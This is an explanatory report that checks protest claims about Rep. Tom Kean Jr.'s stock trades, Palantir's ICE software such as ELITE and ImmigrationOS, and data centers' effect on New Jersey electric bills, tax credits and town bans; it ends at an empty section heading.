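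But Kean's arrangement is not blind in the ordinary sense, because he must disclose his trades and signs a list of them within weeks. Members need not disclose the details of an approved blind trust. Kean may not have known beforehand that the partnership would buy nVent, but he knew that it had by April 18, 2025, when he signed the report. From then on he could have considered how his votes would affect those shares, which is a real weakness in the arrangement because he sits on a committee that deals with AI.

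Kean could also have taken the simpler step of selling his individual stocks and moving the money into exchange-traded funds, which hold shares in many companies at once. Mikie Sherrill, then a New Jersey congresswoman and now the state's governor, did this in 2019. Kean might have needed his siblings' agreement to do the same with the family partnership, but he does not appear to have needed it for the State Street account, which held most of his Microsoft and Oracle shares.

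### The bill Kean voted for

The House passed the Stop Insider Trading Act on July 22, 2026, by 232 votes to 198. The bill would prevent members of Congress, their spouses and their dependent children from buying shares in individual companies. They could keep shares they already own, and could sell them if they gave 7 to 14 days' public notice. The fine for a violation would be $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to NOTUS's *House Lawmakers Pass Bill Restricting Congressional Stock Trading* (2026). Members would also have to forfeit any net gain from the sale, according to the Office of Rep. Yakym.

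The bill would still let members automatically reinvest dividends in the same company and buy shares for their parents, as Legis1 explains. They could also buy investment funds and interests in small businesses, and the bill exempts some trusts with independent trustees. The president is exempt too, according to Fortune (2026).

If the bill had been law and had applied to the Kean Family Partnership, it would have stopped all six purchases in the table. It would have allowed the three sales that produced the profit, provided notice was given. Kean could also have kept his Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet shares. It is unclear whether the exception for trusts would have covered the partnership, which has outside managers but is not formally a trust.

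The notice rule would fit awkwardly with a blind structure. Kean's managers sold between $1,001 and $15,000 of his Alphabet shares on the day of the vote, according to the *Periodic Transaction Report* he signed on August 18 (Clerk of the House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would have required someone to announce that sale for him at least a week earlier, when he was supposed to know nothing about it.

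Thirteen Democrats voted for the Stop Insider Trading Act. Most of the others opposed it, and many of them preferred to ban members from owning individual stocks. The Restore Trust in Congress Act would have forced members to sell such holdings, but it never reached the full House. Republicans had also attached a photo ID requirement for voters to the Stop Insider Trading Act, which made the Senate even less likely to pass it. Kean's vote is fair evidence that he supported some limits on stock trading, but he risked little by it, because the bill was unlikely to become law and would have let him keep the stocks he owned.

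### The attacks on Malinowski

The issue of stock trades had helped Kean in 2022, when he ran against Tom Malinowski. Kean attacked Malinowski over alleged violations of the STOCK Act, which the House Ethics Committee was investigating. The 2012 law requires members of Congress to report trades within 30 days of learning about them and no more than 45 days after they happen.

In September 2023, within a year of taking Malinowski's seat, Kean had to make late disclosures of his own. He reported six trades, some from as early as April, according to Wildstein's *Kean self-reports stock trades left off earlier reports* (2023). The family partnership had bought between $4,000 and $60,000 of shares and sold between $2,000 and $30,000. Roberts said the managers had repeatedly told him there was nothing to report, and Kean said he was "deeply disappointed" in them. The episode supports his claim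 that he kept his distance from the trades, but it also made his attacks on Malinowski look worse.

Nebula's *Thomas H. Kean, Jr. Stock Trades 2026*, a page that copies House filings, lists 138 trades for Kean since December 13, 2024, and marks none of them as late. On October 27, a week before the election, his managers sold another $15,001 to $50,000 of Microsoft.

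## What does Palantir do for immigration enforcement?

Palantir makes software that ICE uses to find immigrants, keep files on them and manage their deportation. "Palantir Tracks", the first half of the slogan on the Summit banner, is accurate. The organizers' other charge, that Palantir makes billions of dollars from providing private data to ICE, is mostly wrong. ICE's known agreements with Palantir since 2025 are for software and are worth tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps $165 million including orders under a newer department-wide agreement. Most of the data comes from government agencies and data brokers such as LexisNexis.

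ICE has two main arms. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) investigates crimes such as drug smuggling and sex trafficking, while Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) arrests and deports immigrants. Palantir has worked for ICE since about 2011, at first mainly for HSI. In 2025 it began building tools for ERO as well.

### The case management system

HSI agents keep their files in Investigative Case Management (ICM), which runs on Palantir's software. An agent can open a record on a person, add what the agency has gathered and look for links to other people and cases. When ICE explained in 2025 why it wanted Palantir for a larger project, it said an analytical layer on top of ICM helps it see relationships and so identify criminal networks, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. Palantir's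 systems were already taking in data from ICE, other parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and outside sources.

The current contract seems to date from fiscal year 2022, judging by its number. ICE paid for the newer ImmigrationOS by modifying that contract, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

### ImmigrationOS

On April 11, 2025, ICE awarded Palantir $30 million to build the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. ICE renewed the contract on September 25, bringing the total to about $60 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025), a Washington Post investigation. The system is meant to help ICE choose and arrest people for deportation, make deportations quicker and cheaper, and track in "near real-time" who leaves the country voluntarily. ICE also planned to use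 it to monitor people who overstay visas and to target gangs such as MS-13, according to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025).

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that ImmigrationOS tracked encounters at the border, asylum applications and applications for benefits. Less is known about what officers see on the screen. ICE and Palantir declined to tell the Post how many people the system tracks, which agencies supply its data, or whether it has safeguards against mistaken identity. 404 Media reported that the legal group Just Futures Law has sued for the contracts, data-sharing agreements and training material.

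ICE did not seek competing bids. It cited an "urgent and compelling need" and argued that only Palantir could deliver in time, partly because its software already had permission to run on ICE's network, and getting that permission can take months. ICE again called Palantir the only possible supplier when it later renewed the software licenses, according to a notice reproduced on HigherGov, a site that compiles contract records. The argument is plausible, but ICE can make it equally well at every renewal, so the early contracts gave Palantir a lasting advantage.

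In October 2026, ICE dropped a planned $5 million to $10 million competition for the system that tracks visa screening and decided to move the system onto Palantir's Foundry platform (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*). ICE did not publish a price.

### ELITE

The Palantir tool most closely related to the marchers' slogan is ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. The technology news site 404 Media revealed it in January 2026 in *'ELITE': The Palantir App ICE Uses to Find Neighborhoods to Raid*. ELITE maps possible deportation targets and gives officers a dossier on each one. Its address data comes from the Department of Health and Human Services and other sources.

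The ELITE app shows officers a person's name, photo, date of birth and Alien Number, which the government uses to identify an immigrant's file. It also shows a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the person's address is to be current. Officers can filter the app's map by criteria such as criminal history, or draw a shape on it to select everyone inside, according to Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, which summarizes 404 Media's reporting.

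Procurement records connect ELITE to a $29.9 million agreement with Palantir. The September 2025 renewal of ImmigrationOS was for almost exactly the same amount, so both figures probably refer to the same money.

ICE's user guide, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes ELITE as a tool for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". Officers in Oregon used it more broadly. One testified that the app was "kind of like Google Maps" and plotted people with an "immigration nexus", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. The term could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, even by someone who had since become a citizen. Officers used the map to find areas where many such people lived. According to the testimony, ELITE's leads were also, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

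In February 2026 the judge in that case, Mustafa Kasubhai, found that ICE had probably made unlawful warrantless arrests in Oregon, and wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over farmworker towns. His ruling gives some support to a protester's phrase, "ICE Attacks." ICE made more than 51,000 arrests in July 2026 alone, but it is unclear how many of its arrests began with a lead from ELITE.

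The ELITE app spread quickly, and five ICE officials said it came standard on every deportation officer's phone, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). One officer hired in ICE's recent expansion said new recruits could open it before their background checks were complete. Loftus also found that the government had never published the privacy assessment the law requires for the app.

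### One person's records

Rosa, a hypothetical immigrant, arrived in New Jersey on a tourist visa in 2021, applied for asylum and lost her case, but stayed. In 2025 a hospital billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, for her emergency surgery.

The government now has several files on Rosa. Immigration agencies have her photo, her asylum application and her Alien Number, but their address for her is years out of date, so their file alone wouldn't show where to find her. Medicaid has her new address, and a data broker may have it too.

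In early 2026, ICE could get home addresses from Medicaid records. More than 20 states had sued to stop the sharing, but in December 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, let ICE receive the home addresses, birth dates and immigration status of people in those states who lacked lawful status. Officials were also working to share data from states outside the lawsuit.

Someone then has to work out that the asylum seeker and the hospital patient are the same person. Once the records are joined, Rosa appears on ELITE's map at her new address. If the broker's address matches Medicaid's, it might score 90, while the old address alone might have scored 30. (These scores are made up, to show how a second source could matter.)

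An officer draws a shape on a map around Rosa's apartment complex and sees dossiers on her and her neighbors. Her brother, who became a citizen in 2023, might also be on the map because he once applied for a green card.

Officers go there before dawn and check license plates. Rosa's cousin drives away in Rosa's car. In Woodburn, Oregon, officers followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without first confirming who was driving. They then photographed a woman and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify, an app separate from ELITE. The first search returned a "similar person" and the second returned someone else. Officers could likewise follow Rosa's car without knowing that her cousin is driving, then misidentify the cousin.

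If ICE does arrest Rosa, it can use ImmigrationOS to help manage her deportation. If she leaves the country on her own, the system is supposed to record that too.

### How much ICE pays

The known agreements since 2025 are far short of "billions":

| Agreement | Date | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ImmigrationOS, first award | April 2025 | $30 million |
| ImmigrationOS renewal, probably including ELITE | September 2025 | About $30 million |
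| DHS-wide software agreement | February 2026 | Up to $1 billion over five years; $104.9 million committed by late May 2026 |
| Visa-screening system | October 2026 | Not published |

The $1 billion is a ceiling. Under the agreement, DHS pays only for the Palantir software its agencies order, at prices settled in advance, as SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B* (2026) explained. Palantir was the only bidder, according to HigherGov (2026). Other parts of DHS can use the agreement too, so it is unclear how much of the $104.9 million was for ICE. If all of it was, ICE's total since April 2025 would be about $165 million, plus whatever the visa-screening system costs.

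That leaves out what ICE paid for ICM in earlier years, but those payments are unlikely to make up the difference. Palantir received $2.5 billion from the whole federal government between 2009 and 2025, according to *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation* (Harrison, 2026). The marchers' claim would be true only if most of that came from ICE, and Palantir's other federal customers include the Pentagon and the CIA. The $60 million for ImmigrationOS is about 2.4% of the federal total.

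The "billions" may have come from that total. In February 2026, Make the Road New Jersey, the sister organization of one of the march's organizers, put Palantir's federal contracts at more than $2.5 billion, according to *Immigrant rights group targets N.J. Democrats over campaign cash from Palantir* (Janoski, 2026). The group did not attribute all of that money to ICE. The Summit organizers would have been right to say that Palantir makes billions from the federal government and that ICE is one of its customers.

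Future payments could be larger. If DHS spent the full $1 billion on ICE by 2031, Palantir would receive an average of $200 million a year.

### Selling data and selling software

LexisNexis, which sells large amounts of personal data to law enforcement, fits the charge of "providing private data to ICE" better than Palantir does. Three days before the Summit march, Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, reported that ICE planned to pay LexisNexis millions more for data that the agency could put into a Palantir platform. ICE pays LexisNexis for the data and Palantir for the software that uses it. The DHS-wide agreement likewise covers Palantir's software licenses, maintenance and implementation services, according to the federal procurement database (FPDS-NG, 2026).

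Palantir made the same distinction in a statement to NPR, quoted in NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026): "Our customers control their own data and manage access to that data." It said its employees use a customer's data only to help integrate and analyze it, and do not store it or use it for the company's own purposes.

Palantir's staff do more than hand over a finished program. In January 2026, Medicaid officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally, which went beyond what Judge Chhabria had allowed. ICE passed the data to Palantir, which said it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions. When the states asked how officials had made sure of that, the officials replied that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it had been deleted from the chat. ICE later found that half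 a dozen of its own users still had copies.

Critics object more to the joining of records than to their sale. Make the Road says Palantir's tools help ICE "conduct mass data aggregation used to track, target, detain, and deport immigrants". The argument is strong because the government had Rosa's new address before ELITE existed, but only in a health insurance file that no deportation officer would have opened. Once the files were joined, officers could use the address from a medical bill as a lead. ICE itself justified buying the software by saying it helps officers see connections they would otherwise miss.

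The Oregon testimony and the mishandled Medicaid file suggest that ICE was not running its Palantir system carefully. Palantir might reply that any government needs to search its own records and that better software should mean fewer wrong addresses, which may be true of a well-run system.

### Palantir's change of policy

Palantir once shared some of its critics' concerns. During Trump's first term, it refused to work directly with ICE's Enforcement and Removal Operations on deportations. In 2020, Courtney Bowman, its director of privacy and civil liberties, told Amnesty International that the company was worried about "disproportionate immigration enforcement inside the U.S."

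In 2025 Palantir told its staff that it had to expand into ERO's work "to really support the agency's immigration enforcement mission". Executives cited a shift in public opinion and an order from Trump that made immigration a priority for HSI as well. The second reason has some force, because the order blurred the line Palantir had drawn between ICE's two arms. But Palantir could have reduced its work for HSI instead of expanding its work for both.

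Palantir also argued that its software could make enforcement safer for everyone. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has defended Trump's immigration policies and said that extreme skepticism about immigration is the "truly progressive position". He told Wired that he had "pulled things" when he believed customers were breaking the company's code of conduct, but denied that customers were breaking it with the immigration software. But in a July 2025 letter to Amnesty, the company wrote that it was "not an oversight authority" over the executive branch.

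Brianna Katherine Martin, a government strategist at Palantir, resigned in May 2025 over the company's expanded work for ICE. In a public letter, 13 former employees accused the company's leaders of being "complicit" in "normalizing authoritarianism".

### Thiel's role

Thiel founded Palantir with Karp and others in 2003, but Karp runs the company. As a board member, Thiel shares responsibility for its direction, though no evidence has emerged that he was personally behind the ICE contracts or the 2025 change of policy.

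ICE's payments also account for only a small part of the value of his shares. Palantir's revenue in 2024 was $2.87 billion, and its share price more than doubled in the first eleven months of 2025 as investors bought shares in AI companies. The organizers' phrase "the billionaire behind Palantir" is fair for a co-founder, though it gives him more credit or blame than it gives Karp.

### US citizens and protesters

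Palantir says that ImmigrationOS does not track information about US citizens related to undocumented immigrants. This assurance covers only one system and one group of citizens. The Oregon testimony suggests that ELITE's map can include naturalized citizens, and one of the Medicaid datasets that ICE wrongly received, which covered refugees in Minnesota, also included citizens.

Voter records could add many more people to ELITE, nearly all of them citizens. In July 2026, HSI reported that voter data from Missouri, Michigan, New Mexico, Connecticut, Georgia and Kentucky were "pending Palantir entry" into the system, according to government documents described in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026). It is unclear whether Palantir ever loaded the data, and much of it may already have been public. The wording implies that Palantir's staff were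 to enter the data themselves, which seems to conflict with the company's claim that it does not control the data.

The best evidence about protesters comes from Maine. In January 2026 Xenia Pantos, driving a car that belonged to their spouse, Carly Williams, stopped for a few minutes to watch federal agents in Portland. The couple told Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE denies having a protester database*, that hours later a man who said he was from DHS phoned Williams and warned that people who did this were going onto a domestic terrorist watchlist. In March, when the couple drove back from Quebec in Pantos' car, a border officer asked Williams about her own car, which was not there.

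The couple and two other observers sued. In October, their lawyers wrote in *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) that the agent who made the call had created a record on Williams that led to the couple's detention at the border. They asked the court to archive her records in ICM and in TECS, a system used in border screening. The plaintiffs say agents labeled observers a threat to law enforcement, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Agents Reportedly Tagged Protest Observers as a 'Threat to Law Enforcement'* (2026). DHS disputes the claims and calls the case meritless.

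In March a government lawyer had told the court that a search found no data on the other two plaintiffs, Colleen Fagan and Elinor Hilton (Mother Jones, 2026). That does not contradict the claim about Williams, and the plaintiffs say the agent tried and failed to create a record on Hilton. Knutson reported that the observers' files were in ELITE, but the motion refers to ICM, so there is little basis for saying that ICE put the observers on its deportation map.

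ICE denies that it has a database of protesters. In an April letter to members of Congress, its acting director, Todd Lyons, also denied that DHS keeps a separate database of people whom officers encounter but do not arrest. But he acknowledged that ICE collects information on people it suspects of interfering with its work, and keeps that information as an official record even if it never arrests them. The denials and the acknowledgment can all be true if ICE stores the information in a system it already has, such as ICM.

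Some of the wider fears remain unproven. The journalist Ken Klippenstein reported that DHS and the FBI had secret watchlists of protesters with code names such as "Slipstream", and Lyons replied that ICE does not maintain or use them. No evidence has emerged that Palantir itself watches protesters, which some people outside its New York office feared in August. In the documented cases, ICE agents recorded people in software that Palantir made. Much of this evidence was published only after the Summit march.

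### New Jersey families' data

Andreina's claim that ICE uses New Jersey families' private data is likely true, but no specific case is documented. If ELITE is on every deportation officer's phone, officers in New Jersey have it too. LexisNexis is such a large data broker that it almost certainly has records on most adults in the state. It is unclear whether the Medicaid file that ICE gave to Palantir included New Jersey residents, and New Jersey is not among the six states whose voter data HSI named.

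In the clearest New Jersey example, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June 2026 that his department had used facial recognition on protesters outside Delaney Hall, the detention center in Newark. It is unclear whether Palantir's software was involved.

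## Do data centers raise New Jersey's electric bills?

Data centers have raised New Jersey's electric bills by very roughly $7 to $13 a month for an ordinary household. Andreina, the young speaker in Summit, was right to say that families pay for Big Tech through their bills, though most of the increase comes from data centers in other states that share New Jersey's power market. Andreina's complaint about tax credits was weaker. The state had awarded one AI data center a $250 million credit, but the credit had probably cost taxpayers nothing by the time of the march.

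### How the capacity auction works

New Jersey gets its electricity through PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM needs to know that there will be enough power on the hottest and coldest days, so it pays power plants for a promise to be available, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. PJM calls this promise capacity and buys it at auction, normally three years ahead. The auction works roughly like this:

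1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year, which runs from June to May, and adds a reserve. Local utilities tell it about the large data centers they expect.
2. Power plant owners offer capacity at a price. So do companies that promise to cut their customers' electricity use in an emergency.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until it has about enough. The last offer it needs sets the price, and every seller gets that price.
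4. The companies that supply homes and businesses pay for the capacity, according to how much their customers draw at peak times, and pass the cost on in bills.

Because every seller gets the same price, a small increase in demand can cost customers a lot. If a new data center forces PJM to accept a more expensive offer, customers pay the higher price for all the capacity, including capacity from plants that have run for decades. PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, so bills can rise before the data center opens.

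### What a household pays

The table shows the auction prices given in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, the state regulator. The last column is the monthly cost for a household that draws 2.5 kilowatts, or 0.0025 megawatts, at peak. At $269.92, for example, the household pays 0.0025 × $269.92 × 365 ÷ 12, or $20.53.

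| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Monthly cost for the household |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 ($53.60 in New Jersey) | $2.20 ($4.08 in New Jersey) |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $20.53 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $25.03 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $25.36 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $24.71 |

The example leaves out the reserve, losses on power lines and the terms of utilities' supply contracts, which can delay or soften a change in price.

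New Jersey's price rose fivefold in 2025, which in the example adds about $16 a month. People often describe the jump as ninefold, which is true for most of PJM, but New Jersey was already paying more than its neighbors because power lines limited how much electricity could reach the area at peak times.

The average New Jersey electric bill also rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, according to Lahvis and colleagues. Hayes (2026) reported in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* that residents were paying about 22% more in 2026 than a year earlier, or nearly $400 more per household. No other state had a larger increase.

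Bills are unlikely to fall soon. In the latest auction, in July 2026, the price hit a cap approved by federal regulators, and PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it wanted, according to PJM (2026). According to Utility Dive, an energy trade publication, PJM's independent market monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over the previous two auctions. PJM has extended the cap to the year that starts in June 2029.

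### How much of the increase comes from data centers

In March 2026 New Jersey Policy Perspective, a progressive think tank, called data centers "the main driver" of a 20% jump in bills in June 2025. Its *Fool's Gold* (2026) surveys other groups' research and has no model of its own. For this claim it cites a report by the Evergreen Collaborative, a climate advocacy group. That report came out two months before the higher prices reached customers, but the state had already announced the increase in February 2025. The think tank also cites a PJM figure that data centers made up nearly 70% of the growth in demand in the auction behind the jump. That figure doesn't show how much of the price increase was due to data centers.

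Better evidence comes from the market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, which recalculated the auctions without large new electricity users, most of them data centers. In the auction for 2025, those users raised the total cost by 174% but the amount of capacity by only 1.7%, according to Lahvis and colleagues. That implies a price of about $100 without them, instead of $269.92. The household in the example would have paid about $7.60 a month instead of $20.53, so data centers added about $13 to its monthly bill. That is nearly four-fifths of the increase from the year before, so the think tank's claim holds up.

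Another of the monitor's figures leads to a lower estimate. Data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price from January through July 2026, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive. That is about $7 a month for a household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours. This estimate is probably too low for households, because it spreads the cost evenly over all electricity and households use a lot of theirs at peak times. Both estimates leave out any effect of data centers on transmission costs or on the price of electricity itself.

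An extra $7 to $13 a month comes to about $90 to $155 a year, less than half of the $400 increase that Hayes reported, although the periods do not match exactly. Data centers could therefore be the main cause of the 2025 jump without being the main cause of the overall change in bills since then.

Across the whole region, data centers accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions, or 46%, the head of Monitoring Analytics told Utility Dive. The share would be higher without the price cap, which limits how much extra demand can add to the cost. In the auction for 2027, large new users raised the total by 65.5%, but would have raised it by 283% without the cap.

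All of these numbers come from auctions, not household bills. According to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Electricity Bills and AI Data Centers*, nobody had measured the effect on bills directly, so Rutgers researchers planned to study families near large data centers in Virginia and New Jersey.

### Slow grid connections and other causes

PJM's critics blame PJM itself. A new power plant or solar farm needs PJM's approval before it can connect to the grid, and the wait has been long. In March 2025, projects with a combined capacity of 143 gigawatts were waiting, including 79 projects in New Jersey, according to New Jersey Policy Perspective's *Why Are New Jersey's Electricity Bills Going Up*. For comparison, the whole PJM grid had about 179 gigawatts. In 2022, PJM paused its review of newer applications until early 2026.

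PJM replied that approval was only part of the problem. According to PJM (2025), more than 46,000 megawatts of projects had its approval in July 2025 but had not been built because of permits, supply chains and costs. The evidence partly supports this explanation. Of the projects that asked PJM for more time between 2023 and 2025, 29% cited state or local permits and 23% cited supply delays. The three main makers of large gas turbines have long backlogs, and the estimated cost of a new gas plant rose from about $2,000 per kilowatt in 2025 to about $3,000 in early 2026. Data centers are also partly responsible for these backlogs and higher costs, since they are a major source of demand for turbines.

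The auction rules also mattered. Before the auction for 2025, PJM changed how much capacity it credits to each kind of plant, which reduced the amount on offer. Retiring old plants also reduces supply. The state regulator focuses on obstacles to new plants when explaining the shortage, so it is hard to say how much of the increase comes from retirements.

All of this is consistent with the monitor's estimate, which removes the data centers and leaves everything else unchanged. Someone could instead keep the data centers, add the plants stuck in the queue, and conclude that PJM's delays caused most of the increase. Both conclusions could be right, because the price jumped when demand was growing fast and supply could hardly grow. PJM has argued that data centers grew so quickly that costs would have risen even if its processes had worked perfectly. It has an interest in saying so, but it also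 expects data centers to account for about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030.

Some of that growth may never happen. Developers often propose the same data center in several places and then build only one, so forecasts can count it more than once. When PJM checked its forecasts for the summer of 2025, it found that large new users drew 14% more power than expected around Chicago and 12% more in Dominion's territory, which is mostly in Virginia, but 12% less in the territory of PSE&G, New Jersey's largest utility. In three other utilities' territories, none of the expected demand appeared, which suggests that customers sometimes pay for data centers that nobody has built.

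### Data centers in other states

New Jersey had 48 data centers in early 2026, with 12 more under construction or announced, according to New Jersey Policy Perspective. That is a small part of PJM's total. In *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers* (Hayes, 2026), Abe Silverman, who studies energy at Johns Hopkins University, said that most of the effect on New Jersey's prices comes from out of state. He named Virginia, Ohio and Indiana as the region's major data center states. PJM expects demand to grow much faster in Virginia and the Midwest than in New Jersey.

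Andreina's claim does not depend on where the data centers are, because a family in Summit pays for capacity whether a data center opens in Kenilworth or in Virginia. But their location affects what anyone can do about higher bills. If every town in New Jersey banned data centers, most of the increase would remain, and the state cannot rewrite the rules of PJM's auctions, which federal regulators oversee. Kean, who owned shares in data center suppliers and sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was therefore a more sensible target for a complaint about electric bills than a mayor would have been.

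New Jersey's own share of the problem is likely to grow. New Jersey Policy Perspective cites a projection that data centers could use nearly 10% of the state's electricity by 2030.

### The tax credits

In 2024 New Jersey created a program of up to $500 million in tax credits for AI businesses, including data centers. A company had to invest at least $100 million and create at least 100 full-time jobs. At least half of its staff or its revenue also had to come from AI work. Its credit was the smallest of three amounts, according to the program's information sheet, *Next New Jersey Program*:

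- 0.1% of the investment for each new job
- 25% of the investment
- $250 million.

CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that rents out computing power for AI, is the only data center company known to have won a credit. It was building a 392,600-square-foot data center in Kenilworth, about eight miles from Summit, according to Inside Climate News' *New Jersey Hands $250 Million Tax Break to Data Center*. SJ Climate News reported that the project would cost about $1.8 billion and that CoreWeave promised 143 jobs. Under the formula, 0.1% of the investment for each job comes to about $257 million, and 25% of the investment comes to $450 million. Both amounts exceed the $250 million maximum, so CoreWeave got the maximum, or about $1.75 million per job.

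The board of the New Jersey Economic Development Authority (NJEDA) approved the award with 11 votes in favor and no recorded opposition, according to its *November 12, 2025 EDA Board Minutes* (2025). The credit runs for five years, and CoreWeave must stay in the state for ten, according to Greenbaum Law, a New Jersey law firm.

Families were probably not paying for the tax credit when Andreina spoke. CoreWeave expected to open the data center in 2027. As of March 2026, the state had not issued any credits under the program and expected it to cost nothing in the fiscal year ending June 2027. If CoreWeave uses the full credit, the state will give up about $50 million a year. Divided among New Jersey's 3.6 million electricity customers, that is about $14 a year each, roughly what data centers may already add to a household's electric bill in one or two months. The actual cost may be lower, because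 without the credit CoreWeave might have built elsewhere and paid New Jersey little tax.

The state paused the program in June 2026, as Keating (2026) reported for News 12. On August 27, two weeks after the march, Gov. Mikie Sherrill signed a law ending it and canceled the remaining $250 million. CoreWeave keeps its award, as an opinion column in The Jersey Vindicator complained. As a member of Congress, Kean had no vote on these state tax decisions.

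### Water and pollution

The organizers also wrote that data centers use up drinking water and pollute neighborhoods. According to New Jersey Policy Perspective, a medium-sized data center can use more than 100 million gallons of water a year, or roughly 270,000 gallons a day, about as much as a small town. *AI Data Centers*, a page by the Association of New Jersey Environmental Commissions, which is campaigning for a moratorium, gives 3 to 7 million gallons a day for the largest ones. Actual use depends heavily on the cooling system.

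When the students marched, hardly any public data existed on data centers' water use in New Jersey because companies did not have to report it. A law that Sherrill signed on August 27 requires reports every six months, with the first due by November 2026, according to McKillop and McGowan (2026), in *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*. It is unclear whether the state has published any of them. Concern about water use is reasonable in a state that had a drought in 2024 and 2025, but no evidence has emerged that a data center has used up any New Jersey town's drinking water.

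The pollution claim has a clearer local example in Vineland, in southern New Jersey, where developers are expanding a data center to about 2.6 million square feet, according to the radio station WOBM. Residents have complained about noise. The plans include diesel backup generators, and the city's rates of asthma, heart disease and lung cancer were already above the state average. People nearby have reason to ask about the extra pollution, though it may be modest because backup generators normally run only for tests and power cuts.

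### The case for data centers

Supporters talk mostly about jobs and growth. When its board approved the tax credit program in March 2025, NJEDA (2025) said the program would encourage private investment and help make New Jersey a leader in AI. CoreWeave co-founder Brian Venturo promised "more high quality jobs, and a stronger economy" when the company helped launch a $20 million fund for local AI startups, according to the Morristown Minute.

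The argument that data centers create jobs is fairly weak once construction ends. By an industry estimate, a 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people, or one per 5,000 square feet, while warehouses employ one per 600. CoreWeave has promised about one per 2,700, which is better than usual for a data center but still far fewer than a warehouse. Construction work matters to the building trades, though, and Sherrill made union jobs part of her policy.

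Silverman's point about prices supports a better argument for allowing data centers in New Jersey. Data centers elsewhere in the region also raise the state's electric bills, so if New Jersey turned them away, it would still get most of the increase but none of the tax revenue or construction work. Opponents can fairly answer that each new data center raises prices somewhat, and that people living nearby have to put up with the noise.

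Data centers could also cost everyone less if they used less power during the few hours when the grid is most strained. A March 2026 study by Yury Dvorkin and Silverman, which Lahvis and colleagues cite, estimated that connecting them on those terms would save the PJM region $15 billion to $16 billion a year. In July 2026 PJM made a similar proposal that would require large new users to bring their own capacity or accept less reliable service. This would address the cause of the higher bills much more directly than a ban in one town.

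### The town bans

By September 2, 2026, activists had counted data center bans in 93 of New Jersey's 564 municipalities, Hayes reported. A month earlier, Hayes had put the number at more than 25. Most of the increase probably came from better counting. Ben Dziobek, the founder of Climate Revolution Action Network, one of the groups behind the Summit march, said he had found many more bans after "deep research". His coalition had helped pass nearly 40 of the bans. By October 28, ANJEC's count had reached 122, though it includes towns that only restrict where data centers can go.

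Many of these towns were never likely to get a data center. The mayor of Asbury Park, a Democrat, said the decision was "easy" because his city covers 1.4 square miles and has no room for one. In Jackson, a Republican councilman sponsored a ban although nobody had proposed to build there. The towns gave up very little by passing these bans, so the bans are weak evidence of how much residents would sacrifice to keep data centers out. They do support Summit Democratic leader Greg Vartan's remark that the issue crosses party lines.

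Early in 2026, officials in Andover Township, Sussex County, moved to rezone an industrial site so that a developer could build a data center there. Residents berated them at public meetings, and videos of the confrontations spread online. The township then banned data centers. Mayor Tom Walsh said he had been "naive" about the reaction and decided that "all the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness", Hayes reported.

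National Land Developers sued on July 10, arguing that the reversal was arbitrary and "does not constitute sound planning". *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit* (McKillop, 2026) reports the company's claim that the township introduced operating standards for data centers and replaced them with a ban days later. That quick change weakens the township's position, because a court may want to see a planning reason for it beyond public anger. Walsh expected the case to take six months to a year. No ruling has been found.

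Two other developers have each demanded $300 million. Hexa Builders sued Monroe Township, which had changed its zoning to allow data centers on a site in March 2025 and banned them 13 months later. Among other things, Hexa claims that the ban violates the First Amendment because data centers carry electronic communication. The case was still before a federal court in November, when Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, filed a brief supporting the township. E. Kahn Development sued Montgomery Township over a ban passed while the company's application was pending.

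In November, Mount Laurel Mayor Stephen Steglik called a proposed data center ban "irresponsible," citing the risk of lawsuits. Dziobek replied that developers had sued only where they already had plans, so a town should act before anyone applies. The known cases fit Dziobek's account. Hayes (2026), in *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible'*, also found that Steglik and his running mate had received $6,500 from Pennoni Associates, an engineering firm that works on data centers in other states. Steglik said that no firm had approached the township about building one. As in Summit, there is no evidence that the donation changed his position.

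### Sherrill's plan

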